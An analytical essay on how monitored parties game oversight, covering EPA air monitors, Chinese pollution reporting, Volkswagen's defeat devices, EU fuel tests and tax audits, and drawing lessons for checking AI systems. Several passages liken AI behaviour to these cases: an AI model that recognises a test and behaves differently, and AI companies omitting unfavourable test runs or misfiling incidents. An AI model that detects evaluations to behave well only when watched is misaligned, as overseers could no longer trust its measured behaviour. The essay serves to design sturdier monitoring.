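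EPA officials suggested that agencies might be servicing their monitors to prepare them for a pollution episode. Mu and colleagues reply that any maintenance of this kind made the monitors miss the peaks they were supposed to record. Using readings from other monitors within 20 miles, they estimate that PM2.5 was above 15 micrograms on 23% of the days that flagged monitors missed. A shutdown biases the recorded average by the same amount whether or not the agency meant to avoid recording pollution.

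One remedy is to fill gaps in the data with pessimistic values, as the EPA does in its Acid Rain Program, which covers mostly power plants. If a plant records its sulphur dioxide emissions in less than 90% of hours, the EPA can substitute the highest value from the previous 720 hours. The plant then has nothing to gain from switching off its monitor when emissions are high. An AI company that tests its own models and decides which test runs to report could similarly leave out unfavourable results.

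### The Inspector General's report

The EPA's internal watchdog, the Office of Inspector General, later looked for both kinds of gaming. Its *Evaluation of the EPA's Oversight of State and Local Ambient Air Monitoring* (September 2025) compared pollution on days when a PM2.5 monitor was running with pollution on days when it wasn't. The pollution levels came from a model that combines satellite data, weather and readings from monitoring stations to estimate PM2.5 for each square kilometre. The main comparison covered 1,187 sites between 2014 and 2020.

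The table shows how much higher pollution was on "off" days, first in Zou's satellite data and then in the Inspector General's estimates.

| How often the site samples | Satellite, 2001–2013 | Standard error (points) | Model estimates, 2014–2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every sixth day | 1.6% | 0.4 | Inconclusive |
| Every third day | 0.3% | 0.2 | About 9% |
| Every day | 0.2% | 0.8 | About 4% |

The two sets of results disagree about where the problem lies, partly because they define "off" days differently. Zou sorted days by the official calendar, even at sites that sampled daily. The Inspector General sorted them by whether the monitor ran, so its off days also include breakdowns, maintenance and any deliberate shutdowns. It did not adjust for season or weather. That matters little when a calendar sets the off days, but breakdowns and maintenance could be more common at times of year when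 the air is worse anyway. The model is also less independent than a satellite, because it draws partly on data from monitoring stations. In the report's appendix, the Inspector General warns that the simple method, the skewed data and the failure to exclude events such as wildfires may make the estimates inaccurate. Zou's smaller estimate is the more trustworthy measure of how polluters responded to the calendar.

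A second analysis tested 877 sites individually. Of the 423 that had sampled intermittently, 151 had significantly dirtier air when their monitors were off and only 17 had significantly cleaner air, which supports the suspicion about intermittent monitoring. Among 609 daily sites, 22 had dirtier air when their monitors were off and 24 had cleaner air, so the 4% average for daily sites is weak evidence of widespread shutdowns. The Inspector General also calculated that 31 sites would move from meeting the current, stricter PM2.5 limit to exceeding it if their readings included the gap.

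The report states that its results "do not indicate malicious behavior at any specific site". It recommended that the EPA stop publishing the calendar and regularly use other sources of pollution data to screen for suspicious monitors. The EPA agreed to both, stopped posting future schedules in December 2024, and promised a screening tool by the end of January 2026. But the EPA replied that its own analyses did not support the findings, and according to the EPA Office of Inspector General, the agency did not share those analyses.

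Withholding the calendar is unlikely to achieve much. State and local agencies still receive it, and Zou's evidence on warnings implicates those agencies. A factory that learns one sampling date can work out the others by counting every third or sixth day. Screening is more promising because it relies on data that local agencies don't control. The EPA had already tried it in a preliminary analysis in 2022. Of 1,343 PM2.5 sites, 79 were missing more data on high-pollution days than on other days, although the network as a whole showed no such tendency.

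### Automated monitors in China

In China, local officials had the even simpler option of reporting false numbers. The central government judged them partly on air quality but relied on them to report it. Between 2012 and 2014 it introduced automated monitors in three waves of cities. The monitors sent readings in real time and left local governments with almost no way to alter the data directly.

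*Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2022) compared reported pollution just before and just after each city's switch. The study used the exact dates for 123 cities with 654 monitoring stations, according to a summary by the American Economic Association. The air is unlikely to have become much dirtier on the day each city changed its monitors, so a sudden jump should reflect a change in measurement. Reported PM10, which includes coarser particles than PM2.5, rose by 35% immediately and stayed higher. If the new readings are right, the old ones showed only about 74% of the true level. Online searches for face masks and air filters also increased after the switch, which suggests that the false figures had led people to protect themselves too little.

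The jump is far larger than the 1.6% gap in the United States. The two figures measure different things, but one would expect a difference in that direction, because changing a number takes almost no effort if nobody checks it, whereas cleaning the air for a day means closing plants or keeping cars off the road.

Automation made officials turn to the more expensive tactic of reducing pollution around the monitors. In *Effects of Automated Monitoring on Achieving Air Pollution Control Targets*, a summary of their 2024 study, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025) used satellite-based estimates to compare areas near the monitors with areas farther away. After automation, pollution within 3 kilometres of a monitor fell by 3.2% relative to unmonitored areas, while the fall across whole cities was small and not statistically significant. They also found 121 government documents from 72 cities that described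 special measures near monitors, such as restrictions on coal and traffic. Satellites detected less industrial heat near monitors and more humidity, which is consistent with officials spraying water to settle dust.

The clean-up was more localised in cities that had manipulated their data before and in cities whose leaders had better chances of promotion. The same officials seem to have switched from falsifying data to cleaning the air near monitors when falsification stopped working. Unlike false reporting, this gave people living near a monitor cleaner air, but the readings still overstated the improvement for everyone else.

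Some false reporting may also have continued. Turiel and Kaufmann (2021), in *Evidence of air quality data misreporting in China*, compared hourly PM2.5 readings from government stations with readings from US-controlled monitors in five cities between January 2015 and June 2017. The two suddenly diverged more often than chance would explain, mostly when the air was bad, with the government stations reporting less pollution. Turiel and Kaufmann interpret this as misreporting, but officials would produce the same pattern without altering the data if they cleaned the air around their own stations on bad days. The American monitors can't rule this out because they independently measured the city's air, but not the air at the government stations.

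### Continuous monitoring or random sampling

In theory, sampling on random days would prevent counties from gaming the monitoring schedule as effectively as continuous monitoring would. Under the published six-day cycle, a county gets the full benefit of gaming by cleaning its air on about 61 days a year. If the EPA chose those 61 days at random and nobody could predict them, cleaning the air on any one day would have only a one-in-six chance of affecting the record. The readings would also give an unbiased estimate of the yearly average. Measuring on all 365 days would make that estimate more precise but would not reduce timing bias any further.

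Nobody has tested unpredictable schedules on air monitors. Unpredictable visits worked better than predictable ones on Chilean fish sellers, but a national agency ran those inspections and the sellers could not see its schedule. An American filter monitor needs a technician to visit on the right day, and the technician often works for the government that would suffer from a bad reading. Zou therefore doubts that a random schedule drawn up in advance would stay secret from local polluters.

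Continuous monitoring doesn't depend on such a secret, and it has become cheaper. According to the Inspector General, a continuous PM2.5 monitor now costs about $22,500 a year to run, compared with $41,000 for a filter-based one. The Inspector General also reports that the share of PM2.5 sites that sample intermittently fell from 58% in 2014 to 20% in 2023. But continuous monitoring protects only against changes in the timing of pollution. The suspicious shutdowns that Mu and colleagues found were all at monitors that were supposed to run daily, and the Chinese monitors ran in real time while officials concentrated on the surrounding streets.

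Continuous readings can even help a polluter evade detection if it sees them as they come in. In 2017 a Texas state agency gave one company readings from the monitoring network every five minutes. A national media organisation alleged that the company used them to adjust its emissions so that a nearby monitor would detect less pollution. Oklahoma regulators had given the same company similar access, but withdrew it after receiving the same kind of allegation.

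Random selection can still help where continuous coverage is impossible. An agency cannot put a monitor on every street, but it could move some monitors between randomly chosen places, so that officials would have to clean the whole city to be sure of a good reading. Auditors could also choose at random which gaps in the data to investigate. In a 2024 audit of the San Francisco Bay Area's monitoring agency, the EPA examined about 20 data points. The Inspector General estimates that the Bay Area agency submits about 446,000 data points for PM2.5 alone over three years, including nearly 3,000 codes that explain why a reading is missing.

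## Volkswagen: cars that recognised the emissions test

American counties had to know the monitoring dates in advance to game their air monitors, because arranging for cleaner air takes at least a day. A car's engine computer can change how the engine runs within seconds, so it only has to detect that a test has begun. Volkswagen (VW) sold about 590,000 diesel cars in the United States with software that did this. The cars met the limit for nitrogen oxides (NOx), gases that irritate the lungs and help form smog, in the laboratory but exceeded it many times over on the road.

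### A test with a published script

A carmaker needs a certificate from the EPA before it can sell a model in the United States, and the main test for it takes place indoors. The car stays still while its wheels turn on a set of rollers called a dynamometer. A driver follows a fixed sequence of speeds while instruments analyse the exhaust. The sequence, called FTP-75, takes about 31 minutes and covers 17.8 kilometres, with an average speed of 34 km/h and a maximum of 91 km/h. The EPA fixed and published it so that results would be repeatable and comparable between cars.

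VW's engineers knew exactly what readings the car's sensors would give during a test. On 18 September 2015, the EPA issued a notice of violation alleging that VW had installed software that detected emissions tests from the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. If these matched the official test, the car ran its emission controls in full. Otherwise it weakened them, and NOx emissions rose to as much as 40 times the standard.

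Running the emission controls in full used extra fuel or urea solution. Some of the cars stored NOx in a trap that needed regular bursts of extra fuel to clear it, while others sprayed urea solution into the exhaust, and the owner had to refill it. In its plea agreement with the U.S. Department of Justice, VW admitted that its supervisors had realised they could not design a diesel engine that would both meet the stricter 2007 limits and attract enough American customers. In November 2006, an engineer at IAV, a Berlin firm half owned by VW, began turning existing software, the "acoustic function", into what US law calls a defeat device. The term covers any feature that weakens emission controls in normal driving without a permitted reason, such as protecting the engine from damage. Carmakers had to describe and justify every feature that adjusted the controls, so the EPA depended on VW to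 disclose the software.

If the software mistook a test for ordinary driving, VW could lose its certificate. The opposite mistake was less serious, because it only meant running the emissions controls when nobody was measuring. The early version started each trip in test mode, so it seems to have favoured the less serious mistake. Around 2012, parts of the exhaust system began to fail, and VW's engineers suspected that the cars were spending too much time in test mode. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*, they changed the software in 2014 so that cars started in road mode and switched only when they detected a test. They also activated a function that checked the angle of the steering wheel, since nobody steers a car during a test on rollers. VW installed the change in cars already on the road and told regulators and customers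 that it would improve durability and emissions.

### Measuring exhaust on the road

The discovery came from a small research project. After European researchers found that diesel cars emitted four to seven times the NOx limit on the road, the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a non-profit research organisation, paid West Virginia University about $69,000 to find out how diesels performed in the United States. Thiruvengadam (2019), one of the university's researchers, later wrote that "serendipity played a major role".

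*In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) describes how a team put portable exhaust analysers in three diesel cars and drove them around California. It does not name the makes, but WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) confirmed that the two with high emissions were Volkswagens. The table gives average NOx emissions in grams per kilometre, for which the limit was 0.043.

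| Where the team measured | VW with NOx trap | VW with urea system | Third car, with urea system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory (FTP-75) | 0.022 | 0.016 | Not tested |
| Los Angeles highway | 0.61 | 0.34 | 0.05 |
| Los Angeles city streets | 0.99 | 0.81 | 0.07 |
| Hills outside Los Angeles | 1.51 | 0.67 | 0.41 |
| San Diego city streets | 1.48 | 0.68 | Not tested |
| San Francisco city streets | Not tested | 0.82 | 0.05 |

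The Los Angeles city route is the most revealing because it largely follows the streets on which engineers had based the laboratory sequence decades earlier. On this route, the two Volkswagens emitted about 45 and 50 times as much NOx as they did in the laboratory. Traffic was slower than in the laboratory sequence, but that does not explain so large a difference well. Starting with a warm engine should also have helped keep emissions lower in the road tests, since the laboratory test includes a cold start, when the emission controls work badly.

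Thompson and colleagues also checked for more ordinary causes. None of the cars reported a fault. When the team measured the same car in the same test with both the portable equipment and the laboratory's instruments, the NOx readings differed by less than 20%. The third car's emissions stayed close to the limit everywhere except in the hills, so a diesel could be fairly clean in ordinary driving.

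None of this proved that VW had cheated. Thompson and colleagues suggested that the car with the urea system might have a catalyst that was too small, or might be saving urea so that owners could refill it less often. VW took advantage of this uncertainty. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, its employees spent more than 18 months giving the EPA and the California Air Resources Board test results and presentations that pointed to innocent technical problems. The EPA's notice says VW admitted the truth only when it became clear that the regulators would not certify its 2016 diesel models without an adequate explanation. An independent measurement exposed the discrepancy, but the regulators got an explanation because they could stop VW from selling cars.

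By then the scheme was almost nine years old, and cars with the software had been on sale since the 2009 model year. In *How They Did It*, Contag, Li and colleagues blame the way regulators tested cars, which was to measure only tailpipe emissions, under standard conditions, without examining the software.

### Why a surprise date would not have helped

If the EPA had tested VW's cars on random days without warning, or chosen the cars by surprise, it would still have found nothing, because the software detected the test itself. US rules already required tests of cars that had covered at least 50,000 miles in ordinary use, but those tests also took place on a dynamometer. Adding another published driving sequence did not help either. In a laboratory sequence that simulates fast, aggressive driving, the Volkswagen with the urea system emitted about 97% less NOx than the main limit allowed,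 but on the Los Angeles highway, at a similar mix of speeds, it emitted eight times the limit.

Every model underwent the test, so the check rate q in the deterrence condition was close to 1, but the recognition rate d was close to zero. A higher penalty could have compensated for a low d only if VW had expected some chance of exposure. Its American penalties and settlements came to about $20 billion, or roughly $34,000 per car. If managers had foreseen that sum, a 3% chance of exposure would have outweighed a gain of $1,000 per car. They presumably expected a smaller chance, a smaller bill or both.

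This kind of evasion requires that it be easy both to recognise the test and to change behaviour in response. A drunk driver in Rajasthan recognises a police checkpoint as soon as he sees it, but he cannot sober up before he reaches it. American counties knew the sampling days, but cleaning the air was expensive, and pollution differed by an average of only 1.6% between sampled and unsampled days. VW's software could do both easily, and emissions differed by a factor of 45 or more between the test and the road. An AI model that recognised a test could probably change its behaviour just as easily.

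A regulator can therefore target either condition, by making the test harder to distinguish from ordinary use or by making good behaviour during the test harder to abandon afterwards. The 2012 exhaust failures show that switching was cheap only while tests were rare and short. A car that had to treat every trip as a possible test would have needed hardware that could withstand running in test mode all the time, and VW was trying to avoid that expense.

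### Gaming the European fuel test legally

European carmakers showed that a fixed test can become misleading even if no car is programmed to detect it. In 2007 the European Union announced limits on the average carbon dioxide emissions of new cars, and it began enforcing them in 2012. Since a car's carbon dioxide emissions depend directly on how much fuel it burns, the limits rewarded low fuel consumption in the official laboratory test, the New European Driving Cycle. Carmakers would have faced an average fine of €1,250 per car if they had not changed the cars they sold.

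Reynaert and Sallee (2019), in *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?*, compared official fuel consumption ratings with fuel purchases by 266,000 drivers in the Netherlands. Most had company cars and paid with a fuel card, entering their odometer reading each time they filled up. Actual consumption was about 12% above the official figure for cars released in the late 1990s and almost 55% above it for those released in 2014. Official consumption fell from 6.2 litres per 100 kilometres in 2006 to less than 4 in 2014, while consumption on the road fell only from 6.5 in 2008 to 5.9. They estimate that about 65% of the apparent improvement since the policy began was false.

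The exact size of the gap is uncertain, because drivers often mistyped the odometer reading and people whose employers pay for fuel may drive less economically. The increase is better established. The gap grew by 34 to 46 percentage points, depending on how Reynaert and Sallee controlled for the car's model, its age and the time of driving. They had no unregulated carmakers to compare with, so they cannot rule out every other cause. But the gap grew at all ten brands they examined, soon after the policy gave carmakers a reason to widen it.

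Much of this gaming was legal, or at least not expressly forbidden. Carmakers could remove optional equipment to make the test car lighter, tape over the seams in its bodywork, take off the side mirrors and over-inflate the tyres. They could also tune an engine to run especially efficiently at the speeds in the test. Reynaert and Sallee did not measure how much each method contributed, which matters because the methods need different remedies. Testing cars picked from a showroom would stop carmakers from taping seams and removing mirrors, but an engine tuned to the test would keep its advantage in any car the regulator picked.

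Customers may also have had little reason to object. In Reynaert and Sallee's simulations, gaming let carmakers meet the limits more cheaply, and buyers gained more from the resulting lower prices than they lost from the misleading ratings. The harm fell mainly on the climate. A regulator in this position can't count on the firm's customers to act as a second monitor.

### Tests on the road and meters in the car

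Before the VW scandal, a European Commission working group was already considering two ways to make emissions tests harder to game. One was to keep the laboratory test but generate a new random sequence of speeds each time. Software could then no longer match a car's speed against a published table, but it could still detect that nobody was turning the steering wheel. The other was to measure emissions on the road with portable equipment. The EU chose this, adding a road test to the laboratory test for new models from September 2017. The rules at first let cars emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory NOx limit on the road, a margin the EU has since reduced. Authorities also began road tests of cars already in use, which can catch a carmaker that prepares a special car for certification.

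A week after its notice to VW, the US EPA announced that it would add screening for defeat devices to its tests. The civil settlement required VW to test its own cars on the road with the same type of portable equipment that had exposed it.

Road tests are harder for a car to recognise than laboratory tests, but recognition is still possible. The West Virginia team's equipment added about 150 kilograms to each Volkswagen, but a car that used the extra weight to detect a test could be misled by a family's luggage. The European rules, however, define which trips count, including the permitted range of temperatures and altitudes, and a carmaker can weaken the controls outside that range. Software can also respond to test conditions without identifying a test. ICCT (2019) reported that two Mercedes models, the C180 and C200, probably had several defeat devices that made their NOx controls work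 best under the conditions of the official test.

The EU introduced a more realistic laboratory test for fuel consumption in 2017 and later required new cars to carry meters that record the fuel they use. The European Commission's first report on the readings, published in 2024, found that petrol cars registered in 2021 used 23.7% more fuel than their official ratings and diesel cars 18.1% more. These gaps are much smaller than the almost 55% that Reynaert and Sallee found for 2014, but the 2014 figure comes from different drivers and a different laboratory test. A more demanding test raises the official rating, which narrows the gap even if carmakers game the test as much as before.

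Plug-in hybrids, which can run on a battery or on fuel, emitted about 3.5 times as much carbon dioxide as their ratings implied, mainly because owners charged them much less often than the test assumed. Even an honest carmaker would therefore have received a misleading rating. The meters can reveal such errors because they cover ordinary driving, with no separate test for a car to recognise, but the carmaker builds them.

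## Firms and taxpayers after an audit or a new reporting rule

Unlike a carmaker, which builds the meter that records its cars' fuel use, most employees don't control what the tax authority learns about their pay, because their employer reports it too. Under this system, which economists call third-party reporting, an employer, bank or business customer tells the authority what it paid someone, and a computer compares the figure with that person's tax return. For income reported this way, the check rate q and the recognition rate d are both close to 1, because the computer can compare every return and an understatement shows up as a difference between two numbers. For other income, such as a plumber's cash earnings, the authority still depends on auditors.

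### Income that someone else reports

*Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) reports a field experiment in Denmark that tested how much this matters. The tax authority thoroughly audited a randomly chosen half of a representative sample of over 40,000 income tax filers and did not audit the rest. The following year, it sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both halves.

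Danish auditors found almost no evasion on income that third parties reported, but substantial evasion on income that only the taxpayer reported. Advani, Elming and Shaw (2019), in *The Dynamic Effects of Tax Audits*, compared some of the Danish figures with their own results from random audits in Britain.

| Type of income | Share of income underreported, Denmark | Same, Britain | Share of recipients who broke the rules, Denmark | Same, Britain |
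|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-employment | 14.9% | 26.1% | 44.9% | 58.7% |
| Dividends | 2.3% | 5.2% | 2.2% | 10.5% |
| Employment | 1.1% | 3.5% | 2.6% | 28.5% |

The British percentages are higher partly because only about a third of British taxpayers have to file a return, mostly those whose income is hard to tax at source. Within that group, third-party reporting did not predict whether people understated an income source, but those who did understate it left out less when a third party had reported it.

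These percentages alone can't show that third-party reporting prevents evasion, because people who choose self-employment may differ from employees in their attitude to tax. But in the randomized part of the Danish experiment, both the audits and the letters raised self-reported income, so some people had been willing to cheat when they thought it was safe. Neither had a detectable effect on income reported by third parties, where there was hardly any evasion to deter. So, to answer the question in Kleven and colleagues' title, taxpayers who don't cheat are mostly unable to, rather than unwilling.

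Dina Pomeranz's *No Taxation without Information* (2013) reports a similar pattern in two randomized experiments with over 400,000 Chilean firms. The firms paid value added tax (VAT), a tax on sales from which a firm can deduct the VAT on its purchases. Announcing extra monitoring had less effect on transactions that already left a paper trail.

### Higher revenue, higher costs in Ecuador

Third-party reporting keeps overall evasion low in Denmark because it covers most personal income. A tax on company profits is harder to enforce because a firm that can no longer hide revenue can still reduce its taxable profit by exaggerating its costs.

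*Dodging the Taxman* (Carrillo, Pomeranz and Singhal, 2017) studies what firms did when Ecuador's tax authority first used third-party data on a large scale. In 2011 and 2012, the authority e-mailed almost 8,000 notices to firms whose declared revenue was lower than other records implied, including customers' purchase reports, credit card sales and customs data. It asked the firms to amend their returns for 2008, 2009 or 2010. Those years were already over, so the firms could change only what they reported.

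Only 11 to 19% of the firms amended their returns, depending on the year. Some notices never arrived. Under Ecuadorian law, the authority could prosecute a firm for failing to amend only if it had delivered the notice by hand, which it considered too expensive. The authority had recognised the discrepancies, so d was high, but most firms evidently didn't expect a penalty.

When the notice gave the authority's figure, the firms that raised their reported revenue raised it by 93 cents for each dollar of discrepancy. They also raised their reported costs by 96 cents for each dollar of added revenue (standard error 1.6 cents), so their taxable profit rose by only about 3.7 cents per dollar of discrepancy.

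For example, the firm in the authority's sample notice had declared revenue of $190,500, while third-party records showed $255,300. Suppose it had also claimed $180,000 in costs. In Ecuador, firms gave 15% of their profit to employees and paid 25% tax on the rest, so tax came to 21.25% of profit. The last column assumes that the firm accepts the authority's revenue figure and raises its costs at the average rate.

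| | Original return | Revenue corrected, costs unchanged | Revenue corrected, costs raised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $190,500 | $255,300 | $255,300 |
| Costs | $180,000 | $180,000 | $242,208 |
| Profit | $10,500 | $75,300 | $13,092 |
| Profit as a share of revenue | 5.5% | 29.5% | 5.1% |
| Tax | $2,231 | $16,001 | $2,782 |

The authority has uncovered $64,800 of revenue, but it collects an extra $551 in tax instead of $13,770. If the amending firms had accepted the authority's revenue figures and changed nothing else, they would have owed about $23 million more in total, but the notices brought in about $2 million.

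Carrillo and colleagues conclude that at least some of the added costs were probably fake. If firms had simply forgotten part of their business, that part should have been about as profitable as the rest, but they found almost no correlation between the two (−0.01). Firms also favoured costs that are hard to verify, most often "Other Administrative Costs". And 28% of the notified firms had originally declared no revenue at all, which is difficult to do by accident. Some of the added costs may still have been real, because a firm that keeps sales off its books may keep the matching purchases off them too, and restore both when the authority finds the sales.

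The 2008 notices told firms that there was a discrepancy but not how large it was. Firms that adjusted their reported revenue added only 36 cents per dollar of discrepancy, which suggests that they underestimated how much the authority knew. Disclosing the figure led firms to report more revenue, but it also showed them how much they had to admit. Many matched the figure exactly, even though their true revenue was often higher because third-party records usually miss cash sales to consumers.

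The Ecuadorian firms stopped evading on the item under scrutiny and evaded on another item on the same form instead, whereas the Chilean fish sellers hid their hake. An AI company that had to report one category of incident could similarly record those incidents under another heading.

Ecuador's authority would need to audit firms in person to challenge the new costs, the expense that automatic matching was supposed to avoid. It could instead let firms deduct only costs that are easy to verify, but then it would tax some honest firms on money they really spent. More digital reporting could close some of the gaps, though *When enforcement goes digital* (2025) argues that such systems for VAT burden small firms most.

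### Lasting gains in Britain

Tax authorities still need audits where they lack third-party data, and much of the value of those audits depends on what taxpayers do in later years. The British tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), randomly selected more than 53,000 individual tax returns for audit between the tax years 1998/99 and 2008/09. HMRC told the taxpayers that it was auditing them, but not that it had selected them at random.

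Auditors completed about two-thirds of these audits and found that 36% of the taxpayers had underpaid. The extra tax averaged £826 per audit, including audits that found nothing. Over the next five years, audited taxpayers reported on average £1,230 more tax than they would have without an audit, about 1.5 times that amount. In the published version of the study, *The Dynamic Effects of Tax Audits* (2023), Advani, Elming and Shaw estimate that 60 to 65% of the revenue from an audit comes from changes in later reporting.

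The obvious explanation is that an audit frightens people, but Advani and colleagues argue for a different one. They extended the standard model of tax evasion to see how the effect should develop under three possible mechanisms:

- If taxpayers learn that penalties are heavier than they thought, the effect should be permanent.
- If they come to think that detection is more likely, the effect may fade, but at the same rate for every type of income.
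- If HMRC learns what the taxpayer really earns, the effect should fade faster for income that varies from year to year, because old information about it soon becomes useless.

The results fit the third mechanism best. Pensions hardly change from one year to the next, and the increase in reported pension income was still about 80% of its peak six years later. For dividends and self-employment income, which vary much more, the effect was close to zero within three years of the peak. Only taxpayers whose returns contained errors changed their reporting, as one would expect if the audit mattered because of what HMRC discovered.

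The comparison between income types is noisier than this suggests. Advani and colleagues also compared pairs of income sources within the same taxpayers, to rule out differences between people. The audit's effect faded faster for the more variable source in eight of ten pairs, which they say would happen by chance 5.5% of the time. That calculation treats the pairs as independent, but they come from only five types of income, so the evidence is weaker than the percentage suggests.

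Random audits of individuals in the United States support the same reading. *Once Bitten, Twice Shy?* (DeBacker, Heim and colleagues, 2018) found that tax payments rose substantially after an audit, but the increase was brief where there was no third-party reporting. Taxpayers with volatile incomes soon returned to their old behaviour, and enforcement had less effect on sophisticated taxpayers.

The British audits seem to have worked by raising the actual recognition rate in the deterrence condition for a few years. HMRC's auditors learned about the taxpayers, whereas in Chile the sellers seem to have learned from the inspectors. A check can strengthen or weaken the next one, depending partly on which side learns more from it.

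### Corporations that expect a few quiet years

American corporations at first responded to audits in the opposite way. In *Legal Enforcement and Corporate Behavior*, DeBacker, Heim and colleagues (2015) used tax data and financial statements to follow corporations after an audit. The corporations gradually became more aggressive in reducing their tax for a few years, and then became sharply less aggressive.

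DeBacker and colleagues consider this consistent with firms acting strategically and revising their estimate of the audit risk. A company that has just been audited may reasonably expect a few years without another audit and become more careful as the next one approaches. Von Stengel's inspectee behaves similarly when it waits for the inspector's only visit and violates afterwards.

Laboratory subjects sometimes evade more after an audit, even when a second one is just as likely as the first. Researchers call this the bomb-crater effect, after soldiers who sheltered in fresh craters because they believed no shell would land in the same place twice. The soldiers misjudged the probability, but a company is right to expect a pause if the authority does space out its audits. Advani and colleagues found no bomb-crater effect among British taxpayers, whatever the outcome of their audit.

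The corporate result is weaker evidence of cause and effect than the British one, because the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) does not choose corporations for audit at random. The audited companies' behaviour may have been changing differently from that of other companies even without an audit. The timing still matters for AI companies, because they are also large organisations with advisers who can estimate when the next inspection is due. Choosing inspection dates at random, with no minimum gap between them, would remove the years in which a company can expect not to be inspected.

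### Audits in Pakistan that changed nothing

Pakistan provides an unusually clean test of what firms learn about d, because all of its tax audits from 2013 to 2015 were random, apart from a small number that local offices started themselves. The tax authority had previously selected audits by confidential risk criteria, but taxpayers argued in court that these could be discriminatory. While the cases were pending, the authority chose its audits by computer ballot, in public and in front of taxpayers' representatives.

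Before each ballot, the authority announced the share of taxpayers it would pick, between 5 and 12%. Every firm therefore roughly knew q, but only audited firms saw how well the auditors could detect evasion. In *Detection Without Deterrence*, Best, Shah and Waseem (2021) compared the VAT returns of firms picked in the first two ballots with those of firms that were not picked. They excluded the third ballot because the firms picked in it differed too much from the others.

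In the first round, the auditors examined 3,482 firms and found that 28% owed additional tax. These firms had evaded about 40% of the tax they owed. The largest quarter of firms had evaded 6% of their tax, while each of the other three quarters had evaded more than half.

Best and colleagues looked at firms' sales, input costs, tax payments and several other items one year and three years after the ballots. They found that the audits had no meaningful effect on any of them, even among firms that had been caught. The results rule out a strong deterrent effect, but they also give no sign that audits taught firms to evade more, as inspections apparently did in Chile.

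Best and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that the chance of detection is close to 0 for some transactions and close to 1 for others. If the penalty equals the evaded tax, a firm caught hiding a sale pays twice the tax, so hiding the sale saves money on average when the chance of detection is below 50%. If a cash sale to a consumer has a 3% chance of detection, an audit that convinces the firm that the true chance is 6% won't change its decision. The firm also won't start hiding a sale that the buyer records, which has a 97% chance of detection. Auditors detected less evasion at firms that sold more to final consumers, which supports this explanation. That result shows which sales are hard to detect, but it doesn't show what firms believed about their chance of being caught.

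The other explanation is that detection rarely led to payment. Firms paid only about 2% of the detected tax at the time of the audit and could contest the rest in slow appeals. *A Bird in the Hand*, a later version of the study, puts the share that the authority recovered at 22%.

The deterrence condition helps explain the null result. With a check rate of 5%, even an auditor who finds everything deters evasion only if being caught costs at least 20 times the evaded tax. At 12%, it must still cost more than eight times the tax. In Britain, by comparison, an evader who is caught pays at most the tax itself plus a penalty of the same size. If Pakistani firms could also expect to avoid most of the bill, learning that d was higher than they had thought gave them little reason to change.

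### What could reconcile these results

The studies are easier to reconcile if we ask who learned something from the audit and whether they could use it. HMRC learned about taxpayers' incomes and could check later returns against that information. American corporations could use what they knew about the timing of audits. In Pakistan, firms learned how good the auditors were and the authority learned what firms owed, but a low audit rate and poor collection made both kinds of knowledge less useful.

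This account is plausible but untested, because the studies also differ in the taxes they cover, the kinds of taxpayer and how the authority chose them. Weak collection also can't fully explain the results in Pakistan. *Tax Audits as Signals*, a 2025 commentary from the Pakistan Institute of Development Economics, describes a study of random income tax audits over seven years, with a sample of 55,000 firms. Small and medium-sized firms in that study increased their compliance immediately after an audit. The two Pakistani studies involve the same tax authority but different taxes, and VAT firms may have more transactions that are either impossible or very easy to hide.

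The Pakistani case suggests that detection counts alone may not predict when monitoring will fail. A monitor can detect a respectable share of violations and still deter nobody if little happens afterwards.

### Audit selection by algorithm

Tax authorities choose most audits by risk rather than at random. In Britain, a taxpayer who had to file a return faced a 2.8% chance of a targeted audit in a typical year and a 0.04% chance of a random one. HMRC still needs the random audits, partly to find out which features of a return predict evasion. An algorithm trained only on targeted audits would learn little about evasion among taxpayers already rated low-risk.

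Taxpayers can adapt to the rule that selects firms for audit, as well as to an audit itself. In Ecuador, tax officials told Carrillo and colleagues that a firm's reported profit rate was a key factor in selecting it for audit, and many owners and accountants said they paid close attention to this number. A firm that wants to report a profit of $10,500 looks less suspicious if it declares revenue of $190,500, a profit rate of 5.5%, than if it declares $255,300, a rate of 4.1%. It may therefore understate both its revenue and its costs. Some firms did declare lower costs than third-party records showed, even though this gave up a tax deduction. When the firm in this example adds costs, its profit rate falls only from 5.5% to 5.1%, so a risk score that relied on the rate would hardly change.

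After the random ballots, Pakistan's tax authority switched to a public rule for targeting audits. Best found no evidence that firms responded to the resulting changes in their chance of an audit, so this case does not support keeping selection rules secret. Firms that expect to keep most of what they evade have little reason to manipulate their risk scores, however, so the result may not apply where audits have serious consequences. Best also estimates that better rules, using the same information, could have detected 50% more evasion or recovered 45% more tax. Where firms do watch their scores, part of such a gain could disappear once they learned the new rule.

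The best rule also depends on what the authority wants to maximise. In Pakistan, auditors detected and recovered the most from the very largest firms, but those audits were also the most expensive, and the net benefit was highest around the 90th percentile of firm size. In the United States, Hendren and Sprung-Keyser (2025) estimate that an additional dollar spent auditing people above the 90th percentile of income yields more than $12, compared with $5 for people below the median. If the British results are typical, an algorithm that counts only the tax recovered in the audit itself leaves out more than half of the benefit.

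Automation has also changed how tax authorities audit the taxpayers they select. In the 1990s, the IRS conducted over 80% of its audits of individuals in person, but by 2023 it handled about 85% by mail. Beer, Erard and colleagues (2025), in *Tax Audits and Their Effects on Tax Compliance*, attribute the change to tight budgets and to advances in digitalisation and artificial intelligence. An in-person audit costs $6,418 on average, and a mail audit costs $564.

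Beer and colleagues studied how self-employed Americans responded to risk-based audits of their 2014 returns. Because the IRS had not chosen these people at random, the researchers compared them with unaudited taxpayers who were similar on more than 200 variables, including the risk score the IRS used to select audits. Among taxpayers whose audits began before they filed the next year's return, reported tax rose by an average of 42% over the next two years after a face-to-face audit, but fell by 3% in the first year and 6% in the second after a mail audit.

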